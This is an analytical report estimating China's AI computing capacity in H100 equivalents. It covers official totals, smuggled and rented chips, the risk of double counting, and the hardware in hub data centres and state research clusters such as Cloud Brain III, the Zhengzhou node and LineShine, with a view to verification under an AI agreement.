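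The official figures look reasonable next to Zakaria's count. His three groups inside China (legal, smuggled and domestic) add up to 1.82 million H100e, with a range of about 1.1 to 3.0 million if the low ends and the high ends are each summed, as he does. The official total was 1.61 million at the end of 2025 and 1.90 million in March 2026. If officials had used the doubled speeds that chip makers advertise for sparsity, the December figure would represent only 0.8 million H100e, which is below the range, so officials are unlikely to have used doubled speeds for all chips.

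Without smuggled chips, though, Zakaria's count falls to 1.37 million, which is less than the official total for December. He may have missed some domestic chips, or officials may count older and smaller cards that he ignores. The official total could also include many smuggled chips. Operators that report capacity to a platform don't necessarily have to explain how they got the hardware. Xiamen's daily card records, for example, have no field for that.

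### New chips or new counting rules

The official total for AI computing doubled in the second half of 2025, from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS. Officials had already changed how they measured computing once that year. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives the ministry's figures for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS of computing of all kinds, including 90 for AI. Three months later, AI computing stood at 748 EFLOPS and made up 35 per cent of all computing, which implies that non-AI computing had risen from 190 to about 1,390. China didn't expand its non-AI computing sevenfold in three months, so the ministry must have changed its unit, probably by dropping the 32-bit scale that Hanso found the government had used to set its 2025 target.

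The jump at the end of 2025 is harder to explain. A change of unit would have multiplied the total suddenly, but capacity was already climbing in the third quarter and kept climbing afterwards. Still, the fourth quarter added 536 EFLOPS, or about 540,000 H100e, which is more than all the Ascend 910Cs in Zakaria's count combined. The quarters before and after it added 266 and 292 EFLOPS. If the fourth quarter had been similar, the total would have been about 257 EFLOPS lower, so perhaps a third of the half-year's growth needs a special explanation. A year-end rush to finish projects and late installation of H20s bought before the April ban could each account for part of it.

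Some of the construction was certainly real. Guizhou, a hub province in the south-west, nearly tripled its computing power in 2025 to over 150 EFLOPS, more than 90 per cent of it for AI, and spent over 22 billion yuan ($3.14 billion) on computing facilities, according to China Daily (2026). The increase was roughly 100 EFLOPS, or 100,000 H100e, so the province spent about $31,000 per H100e. That is a believable price for chips and servers, though a little low if it also covers buildings and power. Beijing added 38 EFLOPS that year and reached 60 EFLOPS, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). Together, Guizhou and Beijing account for about 140 EFLOPS of the computing power China added in 2025.

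There are also signs that officials began to count more of the compute that already existed. The total for June 2025, 0.80 million H100e, looks too small. By then Chinese companies had received nearly all of the 460,000 H100e of legal imports. If half of the domestic chips in Zakaria's count had also arrived, the two groups would total about 0.9 million, not counting smuggled chips. The increase of only 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025 is also surprisingly small for a construction boom. The ministry was connecting more provinces to its monitoring platform at the time, and a newly connected province would add existing data centres to the count as well as new ones.

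The number of data centre racks, which doesn't depend on any choice of precision, rose from 10.85 million in June 2025 to more than 13.73 million in December, according to figures in Huanqiu and CCPIT. This 27 per cent rise in half a year could again reflect construction, a broader census or a difference between the two agencies that supplied the numbers.

A comparison with an outside forecast supports the same conclusion, but only weakly, because forecasts of AI spending have often been too low. According to 谷, the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing at 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and expected 1,037 for 2025. The 2024 figure is close to the ministry's for March 2025, so the two were probably measured on similar scales, but the official result for 2025 was 53 per cent above the forecast.

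Most of the doubling was probably new hardware, with a sizeable minority being old hardware that officials had newly counted. The ministry doesn't expect the recent pace to last. Its target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, also reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), requires growth of only about 37 per cent a year from September 2026.

Corvino projected that China's fleet would reach about 5, 11 or 22 million H100e by the end of 2026, depending on how fast demand grew. According to the newer totals, 2.6 million H100e were inside China in September, so even the lowest projection would require a large amount of rented or uncounted compute.

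### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). By a different measure, based largely on customs records, about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026).

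The lower figure is about ownership. It includes chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but no other Chinese maker, and leaves out both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Nvidia part is about 400,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The higher figure is about location, and covers chips that China makes itself. A rough calculation, with world compute at 20 million H100e and Zakaria's numbers where Epoch AI gives none, shows that the two can fit together:

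- Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips come to about 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.70 = 1.12 million H100e, or 5.6 per cent of the world total.
- Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips, 0.66 million, brings the sum to 1.78 million, or 8.9 per cent.
- Other Chinese makers' chips add 0.20 million, for 1.98 million, or just under 10 per cent.

The match is only suggestive, because the customs measure uses a different method and probably runs to a later date. Customs records could also miss many smuggled chips. But the sum agrees with another Epoch AI statement, that its median estimate for smuggling would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Zakaria's figure for chips inside China would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 million if it used that median instead of his own.

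Zakaria's full total of 2.8 million, which includes the chips abroad, is 14 per cent of the same 20 million. So China's share is about 5 per cent counting what its companies openly own, 10 per cent counting what is in the country, and 14 per cent counting what its companies can use. These figures are also for different dates. The computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a share can be out of date within months.

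### One chip under three headings

A chip can be classified by how its user got it, where it is and who uses it. For example, ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs. The cluster's chips are American in a table of owners, because they belong to Oracle, but Malaysian in a table of locations and Chinese in a table of users. All three tables can be correct, but adding together their entries for the cluster would count the same chips three times.

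Estimates of compute inside China also overlap. If a developer trains on 1,000 smuggled chips in a rented hall in Gansu, any good estimate of smuggling would include those chips, as would estimates of the Gansu hub's capacity and the developer's own compute. The chips may also be in the official total. An analyst who started from the official 2.6 million H100e and added half a million for smuggling, then another few hundred thousand for the leading labs, would count many chips two or three times.

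Even Zakaria's list mixes two of these classifications. Legal purchase, smuggling and domestic production are ways of getting a chip, while remote access mainly describes where the chip is. The groups overlap if chips move between them, and some may have. Epoch AI mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing ones may have gone to China. An analyst who used Megaspeed's orders to estimate remote access and its shortfall to estimate smuggling would count the missing chips twice.

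The denominator for coverage has to count compute by user, meaning the company that runs the work, wherever its customers are. On Zakaria's figures, the denominator is 2.8 million H100e, with 64 per cent in China and 36 per cent abroad. The official total for September 2026 could update only the part in China. Adding it to Zakaria's April estimate for remote access would give about 3.6 million H100e, but would understate the foreign share if Chinese companies kept renting more chips abroad over the summer.

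## Hardware in the hubs and local computing centres

In the official totals, a petaflop (one PFLOPS) from a new Huawei cluster counts the same as one from gaming cards in a county data centre. An agreement on advanced AI would have to treat them differently, because only some of this capacity is frontier-relevant compute, meaning it could train the strongest models or serve them to large numbers of people. Whether a site qualifies depends on how fast each chip calculates and reads its memory, how fast the chips exchange data, how many chips the site has, how good their software is and how often they fail.

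### What training and serving need

During pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The chips have to combine their results after every batch, so one slow chip or link delays the rest. One failure can halt the job until operators restart it from the last saved copy. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Ten centres with 1,000 chips each can't easily replace one centre with 10,000, because links between cities are much slower than links inside a building.

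Serving a finished model is less demanding than training one. A company can put copies of the model in many places, and a breakdown affects only the people using the copy that failed. The largest models still need fast links, because each copy is spread over dozens of chips that constantly exchange small messages, but those links only have to connect one group of chips. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports that Peng Li, chief technology officer of the Chinese chip company MetaX, considers 64 cards enough for many current models. Distance matters little for a chatbot. Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) puts the signal delay between Hami in Xinjiang and Chongqing at about 50 milliseconds, which is too long for controlling a car but hardly noticeable in a written answer.

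Reinforcement learning falls in between. The developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the model so that successful approaches become more likely. Generating the attempts is much the same work as serving users, and it can take up most of the computing. Adjusting the model still needs a tightly connected cluster, but the chips that generate the attempts can be slower or further away, as long as they regularly receive an updated copy of the model. A developer that relies more on reinforcement learning therefore has more use for slower, scattered hardware.

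### What H100e misses

H100e measures only how fast a chip calculates, which makes it a poor guide to the H20. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model out of its memory again for every token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second and an H100 reads 3.35, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. With one user at a time, the highest possible speeds are:

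4,000 GB ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second on an H20

3,350 GB ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second on an H100

The H20 generates text a fifth faster than the H100, with 15 per cent of its arithmetic capacity. It is much slower at processing the user's question, because a chip processes all the question's tokens together and needs to read the model only once, so arithmetic limits the speed. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per parameter, so a 10,000-token document would take 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 on an H20.

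Serving many users at once also changes the comparison, because the chip can read the model from memory once and produce a token for each user. The H20's arithmetic speed limits it to about 2,100 tokens a second across all users. An H100 reaches that output with 44 users, and its own limit is about 14,000 tokens a second. Neither chip gets this close to its specifications in practice, and long conversations favour the H20 because a chip has to read each one from memory separately. The H20 is therefore good for long answers, long conversations and generating attempts in reinforcement learning, but weak for pretraining. Measured by memory speed, China's H20s would be equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the figure based on arithmetic.

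Huawei's chips differ from one another in the same way. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI and Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*:

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 0.48 |
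| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.19 |

The Ascend 950PR and 950DT use the same processor and get the same H100e score, but the 950DT reads its memory two and a half times as fast. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed.

These figures are all specifications, and there are few public measurements. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, compared with 77 per cent by specification. At 60 per cent, the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be equivalent to about 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

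Software can matter more than the chip. In October 2023 the AI company iFlytek and Huawei launched a cluster called Feixing No. 1. According to Zhou and She, it first trained models at about 30 per cent of the efficiency of a similar-sized Nvidia cluster, and engineers later raised that to between 84 and 93 per cent. Epoch AI notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis increased output on identical Nvidia hardware from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip by changing only the program that serves the model. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. A newly opened Ascend centre could therefore do much less useful work than its H100e figure suggests, and then improve without new chips.

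### What the centres contain

No public register lists the chips in each hub. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia, the hub region with some of the largest private campuses, had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier. That 2026 figure is about 15 per cent of the national total. Huawei's campus may account for more than a fifth of Inner Mongolia's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

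*Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* (Lu, 2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus in the region in August that could provide one million petaflops. This figure is harder to believe than other announcements because it is nearly three times the region's total for that month. It must describe a later stage of construction or a different way of measuring.

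Other hub sites use chips from smaller Chinese makers. In Qingyang, a cluster of chips from the Shanghai company Enflame handled billions of image requests for the photo app Meitu during the 2026 New Year holiday, according to Xinhua. Such requests are independent of one another, so handling them is weak evidence that the cluster could train a large model.

Tenders give a rough picture of what local centres want to buy. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, from December 2025, describes three:

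- A company in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, planned a 20,000-petaflop centre with more than 8,000 Nvidia H200s, 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards and 4,500 servers of Ascend 910Cs.
- A project in Burqin county, also in Xinjiang, planned 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with H100s or H200s.
- A company owned by Binhai county, in the coastal province of Jiangsu, wanted 384 H200s.

The Urumqi figures are inconsistent. With the usual eight chips in each server, the Ascends alone would supply about 27,000 petaflops. The mixture would also be awkward to use, because the Nvidia and Huawei chips need different software and the gaming cards lack the fast links of the H200s. A developer would in effect have three separate pools of chips. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026) lists mixed hardware among the problems holding the industry back, along with slow networks and poor matching of supply to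 demand.

Most sites are small. Jiangsu had 284 data centres with a combined 65.51 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). The average is 231 petaflops, or about 300 Ascend 910Cs. An average Jiangsu data centre would need more than 16 months to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3. Sizes vary widely, and some of the 284 probably have no AI chips.

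China had 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each by June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), which cites the industry ministry. If their chips average 0.70 petaflops, as the cards in Zhongwei do, these sites have at least 364 EFLOPS, a sixth of the national total for that month. The share is probably higher, because 10,000 chips is the minimum for each site.

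One of the best documented large sites is a public cluster in Shenzhen, which is in the Greater Bay Area hub region but outside the planned data centre cluster at Shaoguan. Operators switched on the second phase in March 2026, bringing the cluster to about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs and 14,000 petaflops, according to DIGITIMES's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster*. At 16-bit precision, 14,000 910Cs should have only about 10,500 petaflops, so one of the two figures is wrong. If each chip performs at 60 per cent of an H100, the cluster could in principle repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in two weeks, though frontier models have grown since V3 came out in December 2024.

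### The push towards Chinese chips

The mix of chips in state-funded centres is changing because the government now restricts what they may buy. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes guidelines that require any data centre receiving government support to use only Chinese chips, and projects already under way to replace foreign ones. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites Reuters' November 2025 report of a similar directive for all new state-funded data centres. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also offer discounts of up to half on electricity costs to large centres that use Chinese chips.

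The rules affect local governments and telecom operators first because they depend most on public money. Private companies that build with their own funds are freer to use whatever Nvidia chips they can get. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that many Chinese teams ran models for users on Ascend chips and saved their Nvidia chips for training. If that continues, state centres will increasingly hold chips that are leading developers' second choice.

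The rules indirectly benefit those developers by guaranteeing Chinese chip companies a large market. The companies can then afford to fix their software, and customers will find the faults for them. Epoch AI thinks such a cycle could raise the real performance of Huawei's chips faster than their specifications improve, though it has barely begun.

### Idle in 2025, short of good chips in 2026

In 2025 the main complaint was empty capacity. Most racks at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei were unused, and in November many western sites still did mainly general computing and storage, according to Tao.

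By the spring of 2026, customers were competing for chips. In Hami, three clients wanted the same company's computing power, a local official told Xinhua in May. The official also said that the equipment had arrived before there were enough trained staff. The Shenzhen cluster's operators reported 92 per cent utilisation. In July a senior executive at the chip maker Moore Threads described computing power as in short supply (Yang, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*). Chip makers have an interest in saying so, but the other accounts also suggest that demand was high.

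Advanced capacity made up most of the shortage. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, found lower- and mid-tier chips still underused, and attributed this to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. In November Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference that surplus and shortage coexisted, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Customers training models want large clusters, while those running finished models want small ones. Chips that are fully booked at peak hours are idle at night, and the places with cheap power have few customers.

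Zheng also proposed measuring use at three points: whether a chip is installed in a rack, whether it has been allocated to a customer, and whether it is doing productive work. Suppose a centre has installed 90 per cent of its chips, customers have taken 90 per cent of those, and the allocated chips are busy 40 per cent of the time. The centre could advertise 90 per cent use, although its chips would be doing about a third of the work they could (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.32). Shenzhen's 92 per cent could refer to any of the three measures, and the low rack figures from 2025 concern only the first. The figures therefore can't show how much productive use rose between 2025 and 2026, but they suggest that customers had taken most of the decent chips.

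### The desert data centres

The most ambitious plans for Nvidia chips in local centres were in the far west, outside every national hub. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data centre projects. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* (2025) found that the companies behind them aimed to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. It drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings. The companies couldn't legally buy these chips without US licences, and the US had granted none. About 70 per cent of the chips, or some 80,500, were meant for a single compound in Yiwu, a county of Hami. That would be enough for a serious pretraining cluster if they all worked together.

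By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. But the filings gave no source for the chips. Two former senior US officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in all of China at about 25,000, and people familiar with US investigations knew of no smuggling network that could deliver 100,000 to one place. The estimate of 25,000 now looks far too low, but Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered, or could gather, the chips the plans called for.

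The compound does exist. Yu, writing in *Xinjiang Daily* in early 2026, reported that 17 computing companies had moved into the Yiwu zone. By the end of January they had 7,500 petaflops in use and were connecting another 14,500. Measured against the original plan:

80,500 chips × 0.99 petaflops ≈ 79,700 petaflops planned

7,500 ÷ 79,700 ≈ 9 per cent in use

(7,500 + 14,500) ÷ 79,700 ≈ 28 per cent in use or being connected

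Yu doesn't name the chips. Some could be restricted Nvidia models, but Xinhua reported in May that centres across the north-west were using Huawei and other Chinese chips at scale. The funding rules would have pushed a state-backed compound towards Chinese chips too. Developers have probably kept the buildings and power lines and filled part of the space with whatever hardware they could get.

Tuoli, a county in north-west Xinjiang, had a similar gap between planned and working capacity. Companies there had registered projects for 75,000 petaflops but were running 12,500, and expected to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Even government statements about working capacity are unreliable. In 2025 Xinjiang officials described a completed data centre with 24,000 petaflops, which Tom's Hardware equates to about 12,000 H100s. Yet according to Yu, the区域's largest computing park, in Karamay, had only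 just passed 20,000 petaflops at the end of that year. The officials may have used 8-bit figures, in which case the 16-bit total would be half as large, or they may have added several sites together.

### Larger clusters and Huawei's output

China's newest clusters are much larger than the typical local centre. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reports that a cluster at the National Supercomputing Internet's core node in Zhengzhou, intended mainly for scientific research, grew from 30,000 Chinese chips in February 2026 to 60,000 in April. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that the server maker Sugon showed the Dawning 8000, the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made cards, in July.

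Size alone doesn't make these clusters suitable for frontier training. Li Bin of Sugon told the China Securities Journal (2026) that no large model could yet run across 100,000 cards, because of engineering problems and because adding cards improved performance only slightly. But leading Chinese developers had completed full pretraining runs at the 10,000-card scale on the Dawning 8000. Peng Li of MetaX similarly told Zhou and She that China could broadly build clusters of around 10,000 cards but would find it much harder to keep a network of 100,000 stable.

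Failures are one reason. The first phase of the Shenzhen cluster had an average daily failure rate of 0.03 per cent, according to its operators. If that is the share of chips that fail each day, a cluster of 10,000 chips loses three a day, and a cluster of 100,000 loses 30, or an average of one every 48 minutes. Developers can compensate with spare chips and frequent saved copies, but both use up computing time.

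Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining more of them with very fast links. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, against 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can reach any other at full speed. In the SuperPoD, distant chips share connections that may be congested, so performance depends on software keeping heavy traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works. Most large systems of this type in use in China have fewer than 100 cards, according to Zhou and She.

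How many good chips the hubs receive will depend largely on Huawei's output. Two forecasts give a fairly consistent picture for 2026. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, expected one million chips, or two million on aggressive assumptions. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million, up from 800,000 in 2025:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Main source of memory |
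|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Three-quarters Chinese, the rest smuggled |

Together they come to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's expected output that year. Half of the units have slow memory, and the strongest chip for pretraining, the 910C, depends on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about one million H100e a year in 2028. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, but it requires Chinese memory makers to expand about eighteenfold.

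Huawei also plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be the first to come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024. McGuire points out that the Ascend 950 is slower at arithmetic than the 910C, possibly because Chinese factories struggle to make the larger chip.

These forecasts make the ministry's 2030 target look hard to meet. Going from 2,592 to 9,800 EFLOPS would take about 7.3 million more H100e. That is 1.7 million a year, roughly twice Huawei's output in 2026. Other Chinese makers and licensed H200s could fill part of the gap, and a late surge in Chinese memory production could fill all of it. Until then, the hubs can add a lot of capacity for serving models and generating attempts in reinforcement learning, but the largest pretraining runs will probably depend on a small number of sites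 with the best chips.

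## State research clusters such as Peng Cheng Laboratory

Several of China's largest AI machines belong to publicly funded laboratories and supercomputing centres, so whether they are part of the national computing network depends on the definition. A definition based on ownership would include them, because the state paid for most of the hardware. But their operators may answer to the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the main state research body) or a city government, while the NDRC and the National Data Administration plan the network's hubs. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026) lists the networks that telecom operators, local governments and researchers have built separately, and describes the result as a patchwork of partial networks, each covering an industry or a region.

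The three best documented machines are Cloud Brain III and LineShine, both in Shenzhen, and a large cluster in Zhengzhou. All three are outside the ten planned data centre clusters.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain machines

Peng Cheng Laboratory, the Shenzhen institute that runs the national network's test platform, also has its own AI machines, called Cloud Brain. The first, from 2019, used Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. For the second, the laboratory switched to Huawei's Ascend chips and aimed for 1,000 petaflops, as Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported. By May 2023 it was running a service for astronomy and remote sensing on Cloud Brain II. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PengCheng unveiled Nebula System to support international big science projects* (2023) describes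 the machine's AI computing power as "E-level", or about one exaflop, which is only about 1,000 H100e.

The laboratory's best-known model is PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter language model it developed with Huawei. Its developers started training on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, then halved the number partway through to free the rest for other experiments. According to *PanGu-α* (2021), the model was still improving when training stopped, so it was under-trained.

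The design of Cloud Brain II has mattered more than its computing capacity. The project won a first-class national science prize in July 2026. Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) says that it guided the construction of 25 computing centres in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, and that it supports the training and use of more than half of China's large models, including those of iFlytek and China Mobile. A machine of 1,000 H100e couldn't do that much work itself, and the newspaper says that such companies have built more than ten Ascend clusters of 10,000 cards each, so it is presumably referring to the project's design and software. In a declaration, those clusters belong under their owners' names.

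Cloud Brain III is much larger, and only part of it is running. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, announced in November 2023 that it would use Ascend 910C chips, reach up to 16,000 petaflops and "probably be the world's largest" AI computing platform, according to Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023). The laboratory then expected to launch it by early 2025. The first 10,000 petaflops went into trial operation only in October 2026, as 睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026) reported, and construction continues. If the figures are at 16-bit precision:

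10,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 10,100 H100e in trial operation

16,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 16,200 H100e when complete

A new cluster at Shaoguan has 11,520 Ascend cards and 9,000 petaflops, according to IT之家's *开启“算力自主”，粤港澳大湾区国产智算超万卡集群发布* (2026). That is 0.78 petaflops per card. At that rate, Cloud Brain III has roughly 12,800 cards now and will have roughly 20,500. If each performs at 60 per cent of an H100, as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the cards now in operation could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 15 days. Cloud Brain II would need nearly four months, even at its full rated speed.

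The Shaoguan cluster also shows that the official boundary depends little on hardware or purpose. It is about the same size as the working part of Cloud Brain III and so far mainly serves research, but it is officially part of the Greater Bay Area hub.

In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place on the IO500, a ranking of storage systems, according to Cailian Press's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026). Fast storage lets a developer save copies of a model quickly during training, but the ranking doesn't measure how fast the chips calculate.

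### China Computing NET

The laboratory also leads China Computing NET, a project to connect AI centres, supercomputing centres and ordinary data centres across the country and send jobs between them. The China Computer Federation's *中国算力网* (2026) links the project to "East Data, West Computing". Cloud Brain III is to be one of the project's core nodes.

Most of that is still a plan. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Gao described three stages, according to a machine-translated report on the investment platform Webull. In the first, the laboratory gathers data on the country's computing resources in one database, updates it in real time and supplies it to the National Data Administration. Gao said this stage was 70 per cent complete. In the second, closed groups of users, such as a set of manufacturers, will share computing for about five years. Opening the network to the public could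 take another ten or twenty years.

Gao's 70 per cent is probably the monitored share, which officials put at 72 per cent in June and 59 per cent in August. Still, an inspector doesn't need the centres to share work, so a declaration requires only the first stage.

Peng Cheng Laboratory almost certainly knows what machines it has, so Cloud Brain should be among the easiest clusters in China to declare. But inspectors would be checking the hardware against the laboratory's own records, so they would want a second source, such as Huawei's delivery records.

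### The Zhengzhou core node

The largest of the three machines is in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, at the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet. Some sources call this marketplace the "national supercomputing network". The Ministry of Science and Technology guided its construction, according to *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026).

The node had 60,000 Chinese AI chips in April 2026 and has since grown into the Dawning 8000, the 100,000-card cluster that Sugon showed in Shanghai in July. The cluster has been in full operation since 9 July and filled up within a week, according to China Science Daily's *“需求爆炸”！2026世界人工智能大会传出重要信号* (2026). Sugon has also begun work on a second system of this size with a Beijing research institute, according to 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026).

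Sugon hasn't published a total speed for the Zhengzhou machine, but an earlier product allows a rough estimate. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* gives just over 5 EFLOPS for 10,240 cards. If the Zhengzhou cards are similar and the figure is at 16-bit precision:

5,000 petaflops ÷ 10,240 cards ≈ 0.49 petaflops per card

100,000 cards × 0.49 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 49,000 H100e

If Sugon was quoting 8-bit speed, the present machine has about 25,000 H100e. The April version, with 60,000 cards, would have had between 15,000 and 30,000 H100e. Even the low estimate for the present machine is well above what Cloud Brain III will have when complete.

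The cluster's workload doesn't look like that of a frontier laboratory. It handles more than 150,000 jobs a day, according to China Science Daily. With every card busy around the clock, that leaves at most:

100,000 cards × 24 hours ÷ 150,000 jobs = 16 card-hours per job

An average job therefore uses at most 16 card-hours, whereas V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. A few jobs could still be very large. More than 70 applications have run on 10,000 cards or more, according to 今日热点网, and the node's uses include training large models. Many jobs also mix AI with simulation. 环球网 describes researchers in Zhengzhou designing antibodies with a physical simulation and a model of about ten billion parameters. Such work would be hard to classify under a treaty limit on "AI training".

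It is also unclear who would sign for the hardware. Chik reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Sugon, which made the cards, is affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The science ministry guides the wider network, and a manager at Sugon's Henan subsidiary says in *织就算力一张网* (2026) that the node also connects to the national scheduling system. The same cards could therefore appear in the supercomputing network's catalogue, a Henan platform and the National Data Administration's total. Without serial numbers, an official who combined these sources could count the cards three times.

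### LineShine and the TOP500

LineShine is a supercomputer at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. It took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in June 2026 and kept it in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The city seems to control the site, since a planning permit it issued in 2023 lists its own science and technology commission as the land user for the centre's upgrade.

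The ranking depends on one test, Linpack, in which a computer solves a set of simultaneous equations. LineShine solved about 37.6 million equations at 2,198 petaflops, against a theoretical peak of 2,736, according to TOP500 (2026). The test requires 64-bit precision, which weather forecasters and engineers often need because small rounding errors can build up over a long simulation. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so developers usually train them at 16 bits or fewer.

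Chips differ greatly in how much speed they gain from rougher numbers. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, but LineShine is only four times as fast. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives its peak at each precision, which allows a comparison with Nvidia's specifications:

| Precision | LineShine's peak (thousand petaflops) | H100s with the same peak |
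|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.7 | 41,000 |
| 16-bit | 11 | 11,000 |
| 8-bit (whole numbers) | 40.2 | 20,000 |

So the machine that leads the ranking has about as much 16-bit arithmetic as the working part of Cloud Brain III. By the usual definition, which uses 8-bit speed, LineShine has about 20,000 H100e. But its 8-bit figure is for whole-number arithmetic, which is more useful for running finished models than for training them, so 11,000 is the better guide here. (The two methods disagree because LineShine is nearly four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, instead of the usual twice.)

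Even 11,000 may be too high. LineShine has no separate AI chips and runs on 45,360 LX2 processors, which are general-purpose server chips with added units for matrix arithmetic. Dongarra reports that new code ran attention, one of the main calculations in a language model, 13.6 times as fast on average as the best existing code. This suggests that ordinary AI programs would run poorly on LineShine without a lot of extra work.

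Peak speed can also be a bad guide to real performance. LineShine leads the world on HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on memory and communication than Linpack does, but its score of 22 petaflops is 1 per cent of its Linpack score. Neither benchmark closely resembles AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying large matrices at low precision.

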